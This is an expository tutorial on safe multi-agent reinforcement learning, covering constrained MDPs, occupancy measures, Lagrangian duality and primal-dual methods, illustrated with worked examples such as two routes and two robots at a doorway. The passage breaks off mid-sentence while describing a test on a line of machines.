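# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with a safety constraint on each agent: the formulation and why it is hard

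## Reinforcement learning for one agent with a safety limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning studies teams of agents that pursue a common goal while each keeps within its own safety limit. A typical case is driverless cars at a junction without traffic lights. Together the cars should clear the junction quickly, but each must keep its own risk of collision below a set level, even though that risk depends partly on how the others drive. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists intersection management and energy limits in wireless networks among the applications, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) adds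 drone swarms.

For a single car the problem is well understood, and the methods for teams borrow most of their machinery from the single-agent case.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t the agent is in a state s, which for a car might consist of its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent chooses an action a, such as braking, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. A policy is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

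Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step has a total worth of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total,

V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution ρ.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a), for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d on the expected discounted total of that cost:

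maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it meets all of the limits. Many papers instead require a safety credit to reach a threshold, which changes only the sign of the constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the CMDP as the usual model of safe reinforcement learning and gives two variants of the limit, one on the average cost per step and one on the probability that the total cost stays under a bound. All of these limits apply to a run as a whole, so they allow dangerous moments that are rare enough or add little enough to the total cost.

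### Two routes

A small example illustrates most of the theory. An agent chooses once between two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 10 with an accident risk of 0.2, while the slow route gives a reward of 4 with no risk. The limit on risk is 0.1.

Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow route earns only 4. If the agent takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and its risk is 0.2p, so p can be at most one half under the limit. The best safe policy therefore takes each route with probability one half, for an expected reward of 7.

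Here the agent has to randomise. An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimum, because a mixture of actions in a state cannot beat the best action there. An MDP with a constraint may have no deterministic optimum. The half-and-half policy meets the safety limit only on average, since on half of its trips the agent drives a route with twice the permitted risk. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, concedes that it is hard to persuade engineers to accept randomisation, because it makes a system's behaviour harder to reproduce and to account for.

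However, restricting the search to deterministic policies can reduce the reward and makes the computation harder. Szepesvári gives a two-state problem in which the agent starts on the left with probability β and can either stay there, which earns 0 under both the objective and the constraint, or move right, which earns +1 under the objective and −1 under the constraint. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 under both. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the expected constraint total must not fall below zero. When β exceeds one half, the optimal probability of staying left is (2β − 1)/β. At β = 0.75 this is two thirds, and the agent earns 0.5 on average, against 0.25 for the only feasible deterministic policy. The formula also shows that the best policy depends on where the agent is likely to start, which never happens in an unconstrained MDP. Szepesvári also proves that checking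 whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of finding a tour that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once.

### Counting visits

The constrained problem becomes easy after a change of variables. The occupancy measure ν of a policy is the discounted expected number of visits to each state-action pair,

ν(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Some authors multiply ν by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ). Using ν, we can write every expected total as a weighted sum of its entries: V_r(π) = Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a) and V_c(π) = Σ ν(s,a) c(s,a).

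An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers need not be an occupancy measure, since the agent can only visit a state if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. This bookkeeping gives one equation for each state s, the flow constraint:

Σ_a ν(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ν(s′,a′).

On the left are all visits to s. On the right are the visits at time zero, plus the arrivals from every other pair, discounted by one more step. The converse also holds. Any non-negative table that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and the recipe for the policy is to divide:

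π(a|s) = ν(s,a) / Σ_b ν(s,b),

with any choice at all in states that the agent never reaches. Szepesvári's proof is short: once π is fixed, the flow constraints are a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, so the table in hand must be the one that π produces. The same argument shows that an agent gains nothing by remembering its past, because some memoryless policy reproduces the visit counts of any policy with memory.

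The CMDP is now a linear program, that is, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a)
subject to Σ ν(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d, the flow constraint for every state s, and ν(s,a) ≥ 0.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this reformulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes. The two-route problem has one state and one decision, so the program maximises 10ν(fast) + 4ν(slow) subject to 0.2ν(fast) ≤ 0.1 and ν(fast) + ν(slow) = 1. The solution is ν(fast) = ν(slow) = 1/2. Standard solvers handle such programs when the transition probabilities are known and the table is small. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the method does not carry over directly to large problems.

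The linear program also shows how much randomising an agent needs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of non-zero entries is at most the number of constraint rows. With m safety limits, the agent therefore needs one action for each visited state and at most m extra actions overall. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) gives an equivalent result, which it credits to Feinberg and Rothblum. With m limits, the agent can draw once, at the outset, among m + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in a single state. With one limit, the agent draws between two deterministic policies, as with the two routes.

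### Why the problem looks harder in terms of policies

Learning algorithms usually adjust the policy itself, often through the weights of a neural network, and the problem is not convex in these variables. (A maximisation problem is convex if the average of any two feasible points is feasible and its objective value is at least the average of theirs.) Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this with a small example in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*. In the first state, the agent either stops, with a safety credit of 1 and no reward, or goes on to a second state. There, one action brings a reward of 1 and a credit of 1, and the other brings neither. If x is the probability of going on and y is the probability of the good action in the second state, the expected reward is xy and the expected credit, which must be at least 0.9, is 1 − x +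 xy.

Policy A (x = 0, y = 0) stops at once and would choose the bad action if it reached the second state. Its credit is 1 and its reward is 0. Policy B (x = 1, y = 1) goes on and chooses the good action, for a credit of 1 and a reward of 1. Both policies are feasible, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that is not. With x = y = ½, the reward is 0.25 and the credit is only 0.75, which breaks the limit.

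Averaging the occupancy measures gives a different policy. This average corresponds to tossing a coin once at the start and then following A or B throughout, which yields a credit of 1 and a reward of ½. The memoryless policy with the same visits has x = ½ and y = 1. It never takes the bad action, because only B reaches the second state, so A's choice there doesn't affect the average. The set of occupancy measures is convex, although the map from policies to occupancy measures is nonlinear.

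### Putting a price on risk

When the linear program is too large to solve, the usual approach is to replace the limit with a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, μ) = V_r(π) − μ (V_c(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 is a charge for each unit of cost above the limit, and a credit for each unit below it. At a fixed price the constraint is gone. What remains is an ordinary MDP with the reward r − μc, apart from the constant μd, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

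In the two-route example, the fast route exceeds the limit by 0.1 and scores 10 − 0.1μ. The slow route stays 0.1 below the limit and scores 4 + 0.1μ.

| Price μ | Fast route | Slow route | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The last column is the dual function, the highest score any policy can reach for a given multiplier μ. A feasible policy has V_c(π) ≤ d, so its penalty is zero or negative and its score is at least its reward. Each value of μ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward a safe policy can get. The dual problem is to find the μ with the lowest bound. This problem is convex and has one unknown per safety limit, however complicated the policies are. In the table, the lowest bound is 7, at μ = 30.

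The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum. Here both are 7, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not randomise, the best safe reward would fall to 4 while the lowest bound stayed at 7. The gap would then be 3, which is exactly the reward the agent gains by randomising. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, found that the improvement from randomisation also equals the duality gap in control problems with continuous states and actions.

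The multiplier μ is also the rate at which the agent's expected reward rises as the safety limit is loosened. If the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the agent can take the fast route with probability 0.55 and earn 7.3 on average, up from 7.0. This gain of 0.3 for 0.01 of extra risk gives a rate of 30, which equals μ.

### When the gap is zero

For finite CMDPs, the duality gap is zero because the problem can be written as a linear program, and linear programs have no gap when a solution exists. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved a corresponding result for countably infinite state spaces under suitable conditions. The learning literature usually cites a theorem from Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, which covers continuous states and actions and assumes bounded rewards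 and Slater's condition.

Slater's condition requires at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. In the example, the slow route does so with a slack of 0.1. The condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier μ*, though finite problems don't need it to close the duality gap. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes this bound in its proof. If a policy has slack ξ, its reward plus μ*ξ cannot exceed the optimal reward under the limits, so μ* is at most the difference between the two rewards divided by ξ. For the two routes, the bound is (7 − 4)/0.1 = 30, which is exactly μ*. If the limit were zero instead, no policy would have any slack, and every multiplier from 30 upwards would be optimal. An algorithm that searches for the multiplier would then have no upper bound on its search.

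In their proof, Paternain and colleagues examine how the best achievable reward changes as the limits change. They take the best policies for two sets of limits and average their occupancy measures. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so this average is the occupancy measure of some policy, and by linearity that policy earns the average reward and meets the average limits. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, meaning its graph never runs below a straight line between two of its points. A standard theorem of convex analysis then gives a zero gap under Slater's condition, without requiring the problem to be convex in the policy.

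The two routes show why concavity matters. With a coin, the best reward is 4 + 30d as the limit d rises from 0 to 0.2, and then stays at 10. Without a coin, it stays at 4 until d reaches 0.2 and then jumps to 10. The dual bound is concave in d, so it cannot match this jump. It follows the same straight line in both cases, which gives 7 at d = 0.1.

Real learners cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the available policies can approximate an arbitrary one. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 100, and the constant in front grows with the Lagrange multipliers. They also note that many networks in use do not meet the conditions for this result, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid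 by a short unsafe bridge or a long safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the Lagrangian problem exactly at each step, the duality gap effectively vanished. It shrank more slowly with a single approximate policy update per step, and grew when they made the agent's view of the grid coarser. These results all agree with the theory, but they come from a toy problem.

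### Adjusting the policy and the price together

A zero gap suggests an algorithm. The agent finds the best policy at the current price, measures its cost, and then changes the price in proportion to the violation:

μ ← max(0, μ + η (V_c(π) − d)),

with a step size η. The price goes up while the policy breaks the limit and down while there is slack. This version, dual descent, solves a whole reinforcement learning problem between price changes. A primal-dual method saves that effort by improving the policy only a little before each change of price.

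The two routes illustrate the weakness of both. If dual descent starts at μ = 25 with η = 100, the fast route scores 7.5 and the slow route 6.5. The agent takes the fast route and exceeds the limit by 0.1, which raises μ to 35. Now the slow route scores 7.5 and the fast route 6.5, so the agent switches. The slack of 0.1 brings μ back to 25, and the cycle repeats forever. Averaged over time, the agent earns 7 at a risk of 0.1, which is optimal. But its policy is never optimal at any single step, and it is unsafe half of the time. A smaller η reduces the swing in μ, but the agent still switches between always taking one route and always taking the other.

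Knowing the right multiplier does not help either, because at μ = 30 every mixture of the routes scores 7, including the fast route on its own. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible of the rest at a base. The optimal policy chooses between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step. At the optimal multipliers all policies tie, so the multipliers do not determine which one to use. Choosing a fixed penalty weight by hand, a common practice, also fails in this example because no fixed weight singles out a safe policy. The paper's remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training and to make them an input to the policy. The paper proves that the long-run averages then meet the limits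 with probability one, while the reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee applies only over a long time, so the policy in use at a given moment may still exceed a limit.

Another remedy is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a great deal of memory and that the safety guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so the policy an operator receives may violate the limit badly. They reproduce the oscillation on a problem with two actions and one constraint, much like the two-route example, and remove it by adding a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective. With the bonus, the agent's probability of taking the fast route falls smoothly as μ rises, instead of jumping when μ passes 30. The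 probability equals one half at μ = 30 and can settle there if μ is updated in small enough steps.

To bring the final policy within a target error ε, the primal-dual version by Lu and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, up to logarithmic factors, provided that it starts from a good policy. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes roughly three thousand times as many updates. Their dual descent version, which solves the problem accurately for the current Lagrange multiplier before each change to the multiplier, needs about 1/ε² updates, so the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many.

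*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) extends the zero-gap theorem from discounted totals to long-run averages for a broad class of problems. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the theorem can fail when the agent must allow for a range of possible transition probabilities. The proof also relies on the agent being able to realise the average of any two occupancy measures, and a team loses this ability when each member must randomise independently.

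## A shared objective with a safety limit for each agent

A team problem has one objective for everyone and a separate safety limit for each member. Ying and colleagues state it as

maximise (1/n) Σ_i f_i(ν_i) subject to g_i(ν_i) ≥ 0 for every agent i,

where n is the number of agents. The local occupancy measure ν_i counts discounted visits as before, but only to agent i's own states and actions. The function f_i scores agent i's performance, and g_i is its safety margin, which must not fall below zero. Each agent knows only its own f_i and g_i. An agent may also have several safety margins, which changes nothing essential.

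Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. Each decides once whether to enter or wait, without knowing what the other will do. Robot 1 enters with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. A robot gets through only if it enters alone, and if both enter, they collide. Robot 1 therefore gets through with probability p(1 − q) and robot 2 with probability q(1 − p), and each has a collision probability of pq. The safety limit on each robot's collision probability is 0.05.

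Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, illustrate the same danger with two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either car would be safe if it crossed alone.

### States, actions and transitions

Each agent i has a local state s_i and a local action a_i. The joint state is s = (s_1, …, s_n), and the joint action is a = (a_1, …, a_n). The set of joint states is the product of the sets of local states. In the doorway example, a robot starts in the local state "at the door", and one step later its state is "through", "collided" or "still outside". After that, the robot moves to a final state that is worth nothing.

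The transition probabilities also take the form of a product:

P(s′|s,a) = P_1(s_1′|s,a) × … × P_n(s_n′|s,a).

Each factor P_i gives the probabilities for agent i's next local state. These probabilities may depend on the current states and actions of all the agents, which is how one agent affects another. For example, robot 1 moves to "through" if it enters and robot 2 waits, but to "collided" if both enter.

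Multiplying the factors also assumes that the agents' next states are independent given the current joint state and action. If two robots entering together collided only half of the time, either both would collide or neither would, but independent draws would have robot 1 collide and robot 2 not collide in a quarter of cases. The model can represent this case if the joint state already includes the shared source of chance, such as whether the floor is wet, before the robots move.

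### Independent policies

The team uses a product policy,

π(a|s) = π^1(a_1|s) × … × π^n(a_n|s).

Every agent may observe the joint state, but it draws its action independently of the others. In the doorway example, a product policy has two free numbers, p and q. An unrestricted team policy would assign a probability to each of the four joint actions, which leaves three free numbers because the four must add up to 1. Under one unrestricted policy, a coin toss sends in robot 1 on heads and robot 2 on tails, so each robot enters half of the time and they never collide. No product policy can do this, because if each robot independently enters half of the time, they collide on a quarter of their attempts.

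A deterministic team policy is always a product policy, because there is no randomness to coordinate. Without safety limits, and with ordinary rewards, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the agents can act independently without losing reward. With safety limits, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the two-route example, and agents that randomise independently can then earn less reward than agents that coordinate.

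### Local occupancy measures

The joint occupancy measure ν(s,a) counts visits to each joint state and action. To get agent i's local measure, we add up these counts over everything the other agents might be doing:

ν_i(s_i, a_i) = Σ ν(s,a), summed over the states and actions of all agents except i.

Statisticians call the result a marginal, after the totals in the margins of a table. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the first step in the doorway example looks like this:

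| | Robot 2 enters | Robot 2 waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 enters | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Robot 1 waits | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The totals in the right-hand column are robot 1's local counts, and those in the bottom row are robot 2's. These totals do not determine the collision probability, which is the top-left entry. If the robots could coordinate their draws, it could be anything from 0 to 0.10 with the same totals.

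A safety margin that depends only on ν_i can therefore register a collision only if agent i's own state records it. This is why "collided" is a local state in the example. Robot 1 visits it one step after the decision, so ν_1(collided) = γpq, and similarly ν_1(through) = γp(1 − q). Dividing by γ removes the discount:

f_1 = ν_1(through)/γ = p(1 − q)
g_1 = 0.05 − ν_1(collided)/γ = 0.05 − pq.

Visiting the "collided" state corresponds to the cost of 1 per collision in the single-agent case. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the expected total of this cost is the discounted probability of failure.

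The same step is necessary whenever safety depends on the relation between agents. If a car's local state holds only its own position, its local occupancy measure shows how often the car visits each stretch of road, but not how often another car is there at the same time. To limit close approaches, the local state must also include the distance to the nearest car. This should be the distance at the previous time step. The new distance depends on both cars' next positions, so including it would break the assumption that next local states are independent.

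### Utilities that are not totals

If f_i and g_i are linear, the problem is about ordinary rewards and costs. Ying and colleagues allow nonlinear functions as well and call the whole class general utilities. One example is the entropy of an agent's visits,

H = −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_a ν(s,a)

is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its time evenly over many states, so it can serve as an objective for exploration.

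Suppose an agent can be in one of two rooms. If it always stays in room A or always stays in room B, the entropy of the shares of time it spends in each room is 0. If it spends half its time in each, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. No table of rewards can reproduce these values for all three policies, because total reward is linear in the occupancy measure. The even split would therefore earn the average of the other two policies' rewards, which is 0. For the same reason, a reward that makes the even split optimal must make staying in either room optimal too.

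The entropy depends on expected visits over many runs, so an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then stays in one room also scores 0.69, although it never explores both rooms in the same run.

Other general utilities compare ν_i with a target. In apprenticeship learning, where an agent imitates an expert, f_i can be minus the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's. A safety margin can limit the distance from the occupancy measure of a policy known to be safe. Ying and colleagues also use a constraint against policies that are too random, since other drivers need to predict what a car will do. It requires the sum of the squares of the agent's action frequencies to be at least c. The sum is 1 for an agent that always goes left or always goes right, and ½ for an even mixture of the two. If c is 0.8, both pure policies are feasible but their average is not. So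 even for a single agent, general utilities can remove the convexity that made the constrained problem easy in terms of occupancy measures.

The choice of f_i can also affect how evenly success is shared among the agents. In the doorway example, the average of the two success probabilities, ½(p + q − 2pq), reaches its maximum of 0.5 when one robot always enters and the other always waits. The second robot never gets through, but the policy is perfectly safe, so the safety limit doesn't rule it out. If f_i is instead the logarithm of robot i's success probability, it falls without bound as that probability approaches zero, so both robots get through some of the time under the best policy. Without the safety limit, both would enter with probability 0.5 and each would get through on 25% of attempts. With the limit, both enter with probability √0.05, or about 0.224, and each gets through on about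 17% of attempts.

### Why the problem does not split

Each f_i and g_i depends only on agent i's own visits, so it might seem that every agent could solve its own constrained problem. However, the other agents' policies help to determine where agent i goes. The flow constraint shows this exactly. For one agent it was a closed set of equations in ν. For agent i in a team, the visits to a local state s_i′ satisfy

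Σ_{a_i} ν_i(s_i′, a_i) = ρ_i(s_i′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P_i(s_i′|s,a) ν(s,a),

where ρ_i is the starting distribution of agent i's local state. On the left is the local measure ν_i, but on the right is the joint measure ν, because agent i's next state depends on what everyone is doing. Robot 1's visits to "collided" equal γ times the joint probability that both robots enter, which its own counts do not contain.

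If P_i depended only on agent i's own state and action, the right-hand side would contain only ν_i. Agent i could then solve its own linear program if its utilities were linear, and it would gain nothing from observing the others. All coupling between agents in this formulation therefore comes from the transitions. This coupling remains when rewards and costs are ordinary totals, as Ying and colleagues point out.

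In the doorway example, the coupling means that each robot's safe entry probability depends on the other's. Robot 1 may enter with probability up to 0.5 if q = 0.1, but only up to 0.1 if q = 0.5. Suppose the robots plan separately, and each assumes that the other will enter with probability 0.1. Each concludes that it can safely enter with probability 0.5. If both do so, they collide with probability 0.25, which is five times the limit.

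Each robot could instead plan for the worst case, in which the other always enters. Then each may enter with probability only 0.05. They collide on one attempt in 400, but each gets through on less than 5% of attempts. Their average success probability is about a tenth of what it is when one robot always gives way.

The set of feasible policies is also not convex. The policy (p, q) = (1, 0.05), in which robot 1 always enters and robot 2 rarely does, is feasible because pq = 0.05. The policy (0.05, 1), which reverses the roles, is feasible for the same reason. But their midpoint, (0.525, 0.525), has a collision probability of about 0.28, more than five times the limit.

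With a single agent, averaging the occupancy measures instead of the action probabilities solved this problem. The corresponding approach here is for the team to toss one coin and then follow either (1, 0.05) or (0.05, 1). The collision probability is then 0.05, so this is safe. But both robots have to see the same coin, which a product policy doesn't allow.

### The gradient for one agent

Putting a price on each safety margin gives the Lagrangian

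L(θ, μ) = (1/n) Σ_i [ f_i(ν_i) + μ_i g_i(ν_i) ],

where θ_i stands for the parameters of agent i's policy and μ_i ≥ 0 is the multiplier for its limit. The sign is positive because g_i is a margin, so a violation makes it negative.

A learning agent needs to know how L changes when it adjusts θ_i. The answer uses the Q-function. For a reward r, a joint state s and a joint action a,

Q(r; s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a.

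This is the expected discounted reward if the team takes joint action a in joint state s and follows its policy from then on.

A general utility has no fixed reward to put into this definition. Ying and colleagues use the derivative of f_i with respect to each entry of ν_i, which they call the shadow reward. It measures how much f_i would rise if the agent visited that state and action slightly more often. For entropy, the shadow reward is proportional to −log d(s), apart from a constant that is the same in every state. Ignoring that constant, if an agent spends 90% of its time in room A and 10% in room B, the shadow rewards for A and B are in the ratio 0.11 to 2.30, so it should spend more time in B. Once it splits its time evenly, the two shadow rewards are equal. Shadow rewards therefore change as the policies change, whereas the shadow reward of a linear utility is the ordinary reward.

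Write Q_{f_j} for the Q-function of agent j's shadow reward for performance, and Q_{g_j} for the one that belongs to its safety margin. The gradient for agent i is then

∇_{θ_i} L = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇_{θ_i} log π^i(a_i|s) · (1/n) Σ_j ( Q_{f_j}(s,a) + μ_j Q_{g_j}(s,a) ) ],

where the average runs over joint states in proportion to the team's discounted visits and over joint actions drawn from the team's policy. The first factor shows how to change θ_i to make action a_i more likely. It involves only agent i's own policy, because the logarithm of a product policy is a sum with one term per agent, and only one of these terms contains θ_i. The second factor shows whether a_i is worth making more likely. It includes the Q-functions and multipliers of all the agents, because agent i's action may help or endanger any of them.

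The doorway example is small enough to work out by hand. If robot 1 enters, it gets through with probability 1 − q, and with probability q the two robots collide, for a charge of μ_1 + μ_2. If robot 1 waits, robot 2 gets through with probability q. The gradient is half the difference between entering and waiting:

∂L/∂p = ½ [ (1 − q) − μ_1 q − q − μ_2 q ].

The first two terms in the bracket concern robot 1 and the last two concern robot 2. At q = 0.5 and μ_1 = μ_2 = 1, robot 1's terms cancel, so they alone give no reason to change p. The terms for robot 2 add up to −1, so the full gradient is −0.5 and robot 1 should enter less often.

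This need for information about others causes no difficulty in some team problems. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a result from 2000 by Peshkin and colleagues for teams with a single common reward. If each agent uses that reward to follow the gradient for its own policy, the team follows the joint gradient. In the problem considered here, each agent sees only its own reward and safety margin, so it has to receive the others' values and multipliers. With 20 agents, the formula contains 40 Q-functions and 20 multipliers, and each Q-function depends on the joint state and action. Ying and colleagues avoid most of this communication by dropping the terms of distant agents, assuming that influence fades with distance.

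Even with the exact gradient, a team may reach a poor solution. Ying and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, and aim instead for a first-order stationary point, which no small step improves to first order. Under the plain average of success probabilities, the doorway problem has such a point at p = q ≈ 0.224 with μ_1 + μ_2 ≈ 2.47, where both gradients are zero and the safety limit is met with equality. The average success probability there is 0.17, but the team could reach 0.5 if one robot gave way. Every other policy with pq = 0.05 also does better. If two identical robots start with the same policy and follow exact gradients, their policies will stay the same, and no safe policy shared by both does better than this one. In practice, random errors in the estimated gradients would probably make their policies differ.

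### Other ways to set the limits

A limit for each agent is one of several formulations. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) places a single limit on the average cost of all the agents. Gu and colleagues give the team a common reward and each agent its own costs, which depend on the joint state and that agent's own action. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026), each agent's cost may depend on the actions of the whole team.

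| Formulation | Objective | Constraint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per agent, local utilities | Average of f_i(ν_i) | g_i(ν_i) ≥ 0 for every agent i | The agent's own state must record the danger |
| One limit on the team average | Average of the agents' rewards | Average of the agents' expected total costs ≤ d | One agent can exceed d if others stay below it |
| Shared reward, own-action costs | Expected total of a team reward R(s,a) | Expected total of C_i(s,a_i) ≤ d_i for every agent i | Other agents' actions count only through later states |
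| Shared reward, joint-action costs | Expected total of a team reward R(s,a) | Expected total of C_i(s,a) ≤ d_i for every agent i | The effects of several agents' actions may not add up |

A limit on the average is weaker than a limit for each agent. The two are equivalent in the doorway example because a collision always involves both robots, but they differ when agents can run separate risks. For example, suppose two drivers on separate roads each face the earlier choice between a fast route with an accident risk of 0.2 and a slow route with no risk. The fast route is worth 6 more than the slow one for driver A and 3 more for driver B. If each driver's risk may not exceed 0.1, each takes the fast route half of the time, and together they gain 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

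Now suppose only the average risk has to stay at or below 0.1. The best policy always sends A along the fast route and B along the slow route. The gain rises to 6 and the average risk is exactly 0.1, but A runs twice that risk on every trip.

The optimisation will favour this outcome because an average limit applies the same penalty per unit of risk to the whole team. At any penalty between 15 and 30, the fast route is worthwhile for A but not for B, so A uses all the permitted risk. Separate limits have separate penalties, here 30 for A and 15 for B, and neither driver can use the other's allowance. The problem grows with the size of the team. If 19 of 20 robots each have an accident risk of 0.02 and the last has a risk of 0.62, the average is 0.05. If the 19 take no risk, the last robot can be certain to crash and the team still meets an average limit of 0.05.

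For some costs, however, the limit should apply to the average. Mondal and colleagues begin with a planner who has a fixed budget to repair infrastructure after a disaster. Money that one bridge doesn't need can go to another, so a separate limit for each bridge would waste part of the budget. They also assume that the agents are interchangeable and affect one another only through the proportion of agents in each state and taking each action. They can then approximate a large team of n agents by an infinite population, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. A policy that meets the limit for the infinite population may slightly exceed it for the real team, so they solve the approximate problem with a stricter limit.

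Own-action and joint-action costs differ mostly in timing. Gu and colleagues defend the own-action version as realistic because an action has an immediate effect only locally, though others may suffer its consequences later. Their example is a car that crosses on a red light. Other cars may not be in immediate danger of hitting pedestrians, but the resulting traffic may cause hazards soon afterwards. At the doorway, the harm is immediate and depends on both robots' actions. An own-action cost can still cover it if the robots' next state records the collision and the cost applies there, as with local occupancy measures. This requires an extra state and discounts the cost by one more factor of γ.

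A joint-action cost represents the same danger directly and shows why the agents' contributions are hard to separate. There is no collision if both robots wait or only one enters, but a collision is certain if both enter. Starting with both waiting, switching either robot alone to entering therefore adds 0 to the cost, while switching both adds 1. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of difference non-separable safety coupling. It also appears in probabilities. Starting from p = q = 0.1, raising either probability alone to 0.5 adds 0.04 to the collision risk, while raising both adds 0.24.

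Other methods use one team cost with one budget instead of a cost for each agent, including *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) and *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026). A team cost suits harm that no single agent causes. *SafeDiSTL* considers three robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle, where one robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep going forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a crash, their corrections conflict and the robots get stuck. The method therefore calculates how strongly each robot's actions influenced the violation and divides the penalty accordingly. In the paper's simulated transport tasks, this raised the rate of safe success to between 1.6 and 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. The calculation requires a differentiable model of the robots' motion.

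Separate limits do not remove this problem of responsibility, because they identify which agent is at risk but not which agent should change its behaviour. Suppose robot 2 always enters and robot 1 enters with probability 0.1. Both have a collision risk of 0.1, twice the limit. The team could restore safety by halving either robot's probability of entering. The average success probability is 0.25 if robot 2 halves its probability and 0.475 if robot 1 does. The team objective therefore favours making robot 1, already the more cautious robot, enter even less often while robot 2 continues to enter every time.

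## Solving the team as if it were one agent

If a central planner sees every agent's state and chooses every agent's action, the team is a single agent with very many states and actions, and its problem is an ordinary CMDP. When the transition probabilities are known and the objective and limits are linear, the linear program from the single-agent case finds the best policy exactly, but the program can be too large to solve.

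### A line of machines

Ying and colleagues test their learning method on a line of n agents, each with two states and two actions, numbered 0 and 1. We can picture each agent as a machine that is either off (state 0) or running (state 1). Machine n runs at the next step exactly when it chooses action 1. A machine i between the two ends is off at the next step if it chooses action 0. If it chooses action 1, it runs with probability 1 when machine i + 1 is running now, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. Machine 1 runs at the next step exactly when machine 2 is running now, whatever its own state or action. Machine 1 earns 1 for each step it runs, every other machine earns 0.1, and γ is 0.99.

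Without limits, every machine should always choose action 1. The safety limit in the test requires each agent's state entropy to be at least c. With two states, the entropy depends only on the share of discounted time in which the machine runs, and it is at least 0.5 when that share lies between about 0.2 and 0.8. An entropy limit of 0.5 therefore amounts to two linear limits. Every reward favours running, so only the upper one matters: no machine may run more than 80% of the time. (With more than two states, the entropy limit would be convex but not linear.)

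In terms of the joint occupancy measure, the problem is
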